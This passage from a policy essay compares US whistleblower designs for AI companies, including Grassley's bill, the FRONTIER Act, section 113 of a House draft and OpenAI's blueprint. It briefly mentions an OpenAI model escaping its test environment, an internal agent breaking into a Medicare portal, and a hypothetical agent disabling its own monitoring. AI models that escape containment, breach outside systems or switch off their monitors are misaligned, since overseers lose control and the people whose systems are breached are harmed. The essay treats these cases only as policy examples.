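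Sayidali and colleagues, in their August article for Tech Policy Press, call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, mainly because its wording protects reports of dangers that are not yet illegal. They also consider the Great American AI Act draft a step forward, but only "to an extent". They judge each proposal by whether it addresses the particular ways AI companies keep insiders quiet, and they want Congress to act before a disaster this time.

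The sponsors of the combined draft treated whistleblower protection as one part of oversight, listing it in the table of contents under the same heading as transparency and independent verification. Seven weeks later, they introduced the FRONTIER Act without the whistleblower section. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, quotes all six sponsors, and none of them mentions whistleblowers. Rep. Erin Houchin argued for transparency rules by saying that the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", which would also be a good argument for protecting insiders.

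*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, a group preparing comments on the FRONTIER Act for the bill's sponsors, calls the omission odd. The post describes whistleblower protection as the draft's "best-thought-out provision" because it covered the whole industry, workers could not waive their rights, and it had no expiry date. Bullock saw a serious defect in the same section, which he read as protecting only reports of violations. Both can be right, because the post praises the range of employers covered and the durability of the rights, while Bullock objects to the limits on what a worker may report.

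Most public criticism of the draft was about preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." Section 113 arguably falls short of this for a California safety employee who wants to report a catastrophic risk that doesn't violate any rule. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Lau and colleagues report that labor groups also criticized the preemption clause. Those groups would be likely supporters of a whistleblower clause, so preemption may have reduced support for section 113.

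OpenAI wants whistleblower protections included in a broader AI law. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework lists them among seven minimum elements, along with risk evaluations, audits and incident reports. Under the blueprint, employees could report "credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents, or violations of law" without retaliation. This is broader than section 113, since a severe risk need not break any rule. Employees could also report incidents that companies might not have to, because the blueprint's company reporting provision covers critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so OpenAI might not have had to report that breach under its own proposal, but an employee could have.

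The blueprint is only an outline, and it mentions employees but not contractors. "Credible" could also be a stricter standard than the reasonable belief that most whistleblower laws require. OpenAI presents the protections as part of a package in which Congress would also preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. A company could support this package without endorsing Grassley's bill, which would give its workers new rights without giving the company anything in return.

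### Does a separate bill pass more easily?

Supporters of a separate bill can reasonably expect fewer objections, because it does not ask Congress to settle who should audit AI developers or what happens to state law. Several recent bills fit this expectation:

- In January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill about AI-enabled sexual exploitation, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
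- The Senate also passed a bill from Grassley and Senator Peters that strengthens whistleblower protections for federal contractors, as a statement from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley (2026) reports.
- When a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on children's online safety in December 2025, many of the narrower ones had support from both parties. The broader frameworks divided members over preemption and enforcement, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

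The contractor bill is the closest match, since it has the same lead sponsor and subject. But it protects people who work on government contracts, where Congress is looking after the government's money, and AI companies had less reason to fight it. Passing one chamber also does not make a bill law, and the DEFIANCE Act still had to pass the House.

Grassley's own bill has a much less encouraging record. He introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it went to the HELP Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no later action. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. It is unconfirmed whether another senator objected, but the bill did not become law. Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5, almost 18 months after he introduced it.

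Parts of the combined package moved faster. Saxena reports that eleven bills containing most of the Great American AI Act draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, within two months of the draft's release. These bills covered less contentious subjects, such as research and cybersecurity. By mid-September, when Obernolte complained of "a frustratingly slow process", none had reached the House floor and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing.

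Members therefore have fewer reasons to vote against a narrow bill, but the leadership has no added reason to schedule the vote. Similarly, a combined bill may have to go through many committees, but a separate bill can still stall in one, which is presumably why the 22 groups wrote to Cassidy.

Committee jurisdiction may also help explain why the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. A clause about dismissals and back pay would probably have brought in a third House committee, the one that handles labor law. The sponsors had split up their draft to avoid this kind of delay. They have not given a reason for the omission, so this is a guess. Obernolte may also have thought the separate bill already dealt with the subject.

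#### The defense bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote. If the amendment succeeded, the protections would still work like a separate law because they would not depend on an AI regulator.

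Adding a provision to the defense bill doesn't guarantee that it will become law either. PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) reports that Republican leaders left out a ban on state AI laws in December 2025 despite intense pressure from the White House. It was the second failed attempt to pass such a ban. Whistleblower protection is less divisive, but the leaders who negotiate the final text can drop a popular amendment too. It is unconfirmed whether the Grassley–Coons amendment was still in the bill at the start of December 2026.

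#### Where the texts stood in December 2026

Neither design had become law by the start of December. The Great American AI Act draft was never introduced as a single bill, and section 113 is not known to appear in any of the bills drawn from it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the pieces of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Neither the hearing nor the vote is confirmed.

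In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so either design would still need some Republican support. A Democrat will chair the HELP Committee and may be more or less interested in Grassley's bill than Cassidy was.

Sponsors of a combined bill also can't be sure which committees they have to persuade until the House settles who handles AI. Lau and colleagues write that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. It would be clearer which committee would handle a separate bill about retaliation.

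### Dangers, thresholds and budgets

The other arguments for a separate law concern how it would work once passed. The most common is that it can protect people who report dangers no rule yet covers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model might escape its test environment and warned the government before the model reached Hugging Face's systems. Grassley's bill could protect that employee, while a clause that covers only reports of violations might not.

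This advantage comes from Grassley's definition, though, and Congress could put the same definition in a combined bill. OpenAI's blueprint already suggests protecting reports of severe risks within a regulatory framework. A separate law that protected only reports of violations would do little for this employee.

The argument about smaller developers is stronger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If the office raised the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, which it could do without a vote in Congress, a clause tied to violations would protect fewer reports at a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations.

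Rep. Scott Franklin praised the act for regulating "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leaving startups alone. But the cost of audits is a weak reason to exempt startups from whistleblower rules and let them fire someone for reporting a theft. A combined bill could apply its whistleblower clause to every AI company, as section 113 apparently does, but workers at companies exempt from the bill's other rules would gain little unless the clause also protected reports of dangers.

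A separate law would also keep a worker's rights from depending on one agency's funding and survival. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for its new Under Secretary, who would have neither Senate confirmation nor a fixed term. The post compares this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. The board had no statutory basis, and in January 2025 the government dissolved it with a departmental memo while the board was investigating a breach of US telecom companies.

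Closing an AI office in the same way, or cutting its budget, would leave a worker's retaliation claim intact. If the office closed, though, she would have to report to the Justice Department or Congress, and neither has many people who can read a monitoring log. However, the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which has lasted about sixty years because Congress put it in a statute. Only a combined bill, or a second law, would put an AI regulator in a statute too.

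### What a regulator can do with the same report

The arguments for a separate law are mostly about whether a worker keeps her job, while those for a combined law are mostly about whether anyone fixes the problem she reported. Legal duties help because they give her something definite to report and make her report easier to check.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for the largest developers show how this could work. Suppose an IVO, one of the licensed auditors, finds that an AI agent can switch off its own monitoring without anyone noticing. It recommends an automatic alert. The act then sets a series of deadlines:

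1. Within 14 days of receiving the IVO's report, the company tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
2. Within seven more days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

Suppose the company tells the IVO that it has installed the alert, and the IVO approves, but an engineer knows that the alert has never worked. If she tells the Under Secretary, officials can compare her account with what the company told the IVO. They can demand the supporting files, which the company and the IVO must keep for five years, and order an extra assessment to check whether the company carried out the fix. A material misrepresentation in the company's report to the Under Secretary could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

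Under Grassley's bill alone, the same engineer could tell the Justice Department that an alert doesn't work. The department would have no audit report to compare with her account, and the company might have no legal duty to install the alert. She would probably be better protected than under the FRONTIER Act, but her report would be less likely to get the alert fixed.

This advantage is much smaller for developers below the top tier, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates at about five companies. Other developers would not need an IVO. Unless the Under Secretary required more, their incident reports would have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An engineer's account of an incident might therefore contain far more detail than the official report.

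The post also notes that the Under Secretary cannot issue subpoenas under the FRONTIER Act. Aviation, by contrast, has a confidential system for collecting reports and a separate board that can compel evidence after a crash. The argument that a technical regulator can act on reports therefore supports a regulator with more power than the bill provides. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under the act's emergency powers, but only an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. If an engineer reported the same risk to the Under Secretary, the Under Secretary would have no duty to pass it on.

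A combined law could also borrow an idea from aviation, where, according to the post, people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always qualify for immunity from discipline. This gives them a reason to admit their own mistakes, which matters because the person who knows most about an AI accident may have helped cause it. An ordinary anti-retaliation clause does not stop a company from firing an engineer for leaving an account open if it can prove that was the real reason. Under a combined law, the regulator could write rules for near-miss reports and reduce its own penalties for companies that do not punish honest errors, whereas a law with only an anti-retaliation clause would have no such penalties to reduce.

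Regulators can punish retaliation themselves, as nuclear and securities regulators do, but only if Congress gives them that power. The FRONTIER Act would not, and under section 113 workers would have to bring their own cases.

### Intermediate designs

Congress has options beyond the two existing texts. It could keep most of the advantages of a separate law while preparing for a regulator, or it could build stronger protection into the regulator's rules.

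#### A separate law that names a future regulator

Grassley's bill already lets workers report to federal regulators, so a new AI office would probably qualify as a recipient without an amendment. Congress could improve the bill by naming "any federal office responsible for overseeing AI developers" and any auditor that office licenses. This would settle whether an engineer is protected when she talks to an IVO, which neither Grassley's bill nor section 113 makes clear. The law could also require any new office to publish a contact point and answer the people who write to it.

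A separate whistleblower law avoids the disputes over audits and preemption, and it would protect workers even if Congress never created the regulator. Congress would need a second law to give anyone the power to inspect a company or order a repair. The new office should also be one of several places where workers can report concerns and be protected. If it were the only one, workers who told their managers first could lose their protection, as Paul Somers did under Dodd–Frank.

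#### A combined bill with the separate bill's text

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that restoring the draft's whistleblower language to the FRONTIER Act would take a "four-line amendment". But if Bullock is right, that language covers only violations. Congress would do better to copy Grassley's definitions, including the one for substantial and specific dangers. The drafting would be fairly easy because the two texts are already so similar.

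A worker would then have the wider protection and a regulator that could check her account against audit reports. Workers at small developers would also benefit if the clause covered every AI company, not just those that meet the act's thresholds. This design does not make passage easier, because whistleblower protection would still depend on a deal over preemption, and the labor provisions might bring in another committee. Some members might find the act easier to support with the clause in it, but others might see it as a new burden on employers.

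#### A license condition against retaliation

A regulator that licenses developers could make fair treatment of whistleblowers a condition of the license. Such a condition would have fit naturally in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023. Developers would have to promise not to punish staff for talking to the government and not to use contracts that discourage them from doing so. The regulator could act on a broken promise even if no worker sued.

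As with the nuclear regulator's rule, the worker would still need a statute to win back her job or pay. The condition also would not cover companies that do not need a license. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary limit on new releases, would be a more believable threat than suspending a license over one dismissal.

The FRONTIER Act does not license developers, but it contains two provisions that could serve a similar purpose. Congress could require large developers to swear in their yearly disclosure statement that their contracts leave workers free to contact the government. However, the act's fine of $10,000 a day would total at most $3.65 million a year for a false statement. That is about 1% of what the smallest company in this tier spends on AI development, which averages more than $330 million a year.

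The second provision may be more useful. The act directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover the company's "internal governance practices". The Under Secretary could perhaps require every framework to ban retaliation. A large developer must comply with its framework, so breaking the ban could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the yearly audit would check for violations. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow", and a company would have a fair chance of persuading a court that Congress did not mean the authority to cover dismissals. An explicit sentence in the act would be much safer.

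#### Which objections each design meets

| Objection | Separate law naming a regulator | Combined bill with Grassley's text | License condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight over audits or preemption could block it | Meets it | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |
| It leaves out dangers that no rule names | Meets it | Meets it | Depends on the wording |
| It leaves out workers at small developers | Meets it | Meets it if the clause covers all AI companies | Does not meet it |
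| A weak agency could make it worthless | Meets it for the worker's claim | Meets it for the worker's claim | Does not meet it |
| Nobody can check and act on the report | Needs a second law | Meets it if the regulator can investigate | Meets it if the regulator can investigate |
| Only the worker can make the company pay for retaliation | Needs a second law | Needs an added penalty | Meets it |

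The designs can also work together, as the whistleblower statute and the regulator's own rule do in nuclear power.

If Congress passed a separate whistleblower law first, it would have to make sure that a later combined bill did not appear to replace the earlier law. Suppose Grassley's bill became law in 2027 and an AI oversight act followed in 2029 with a whistleblower clause that covered only violations. A frontier developer could argue that the newer, more specific clause had replaced the broader one for companies like itself. A whistleblower would probably win, because courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed another, but she would have to pay to litigate the question. A sentence in the later act preserving existing federal whistleblower rights would prevent this dispute.
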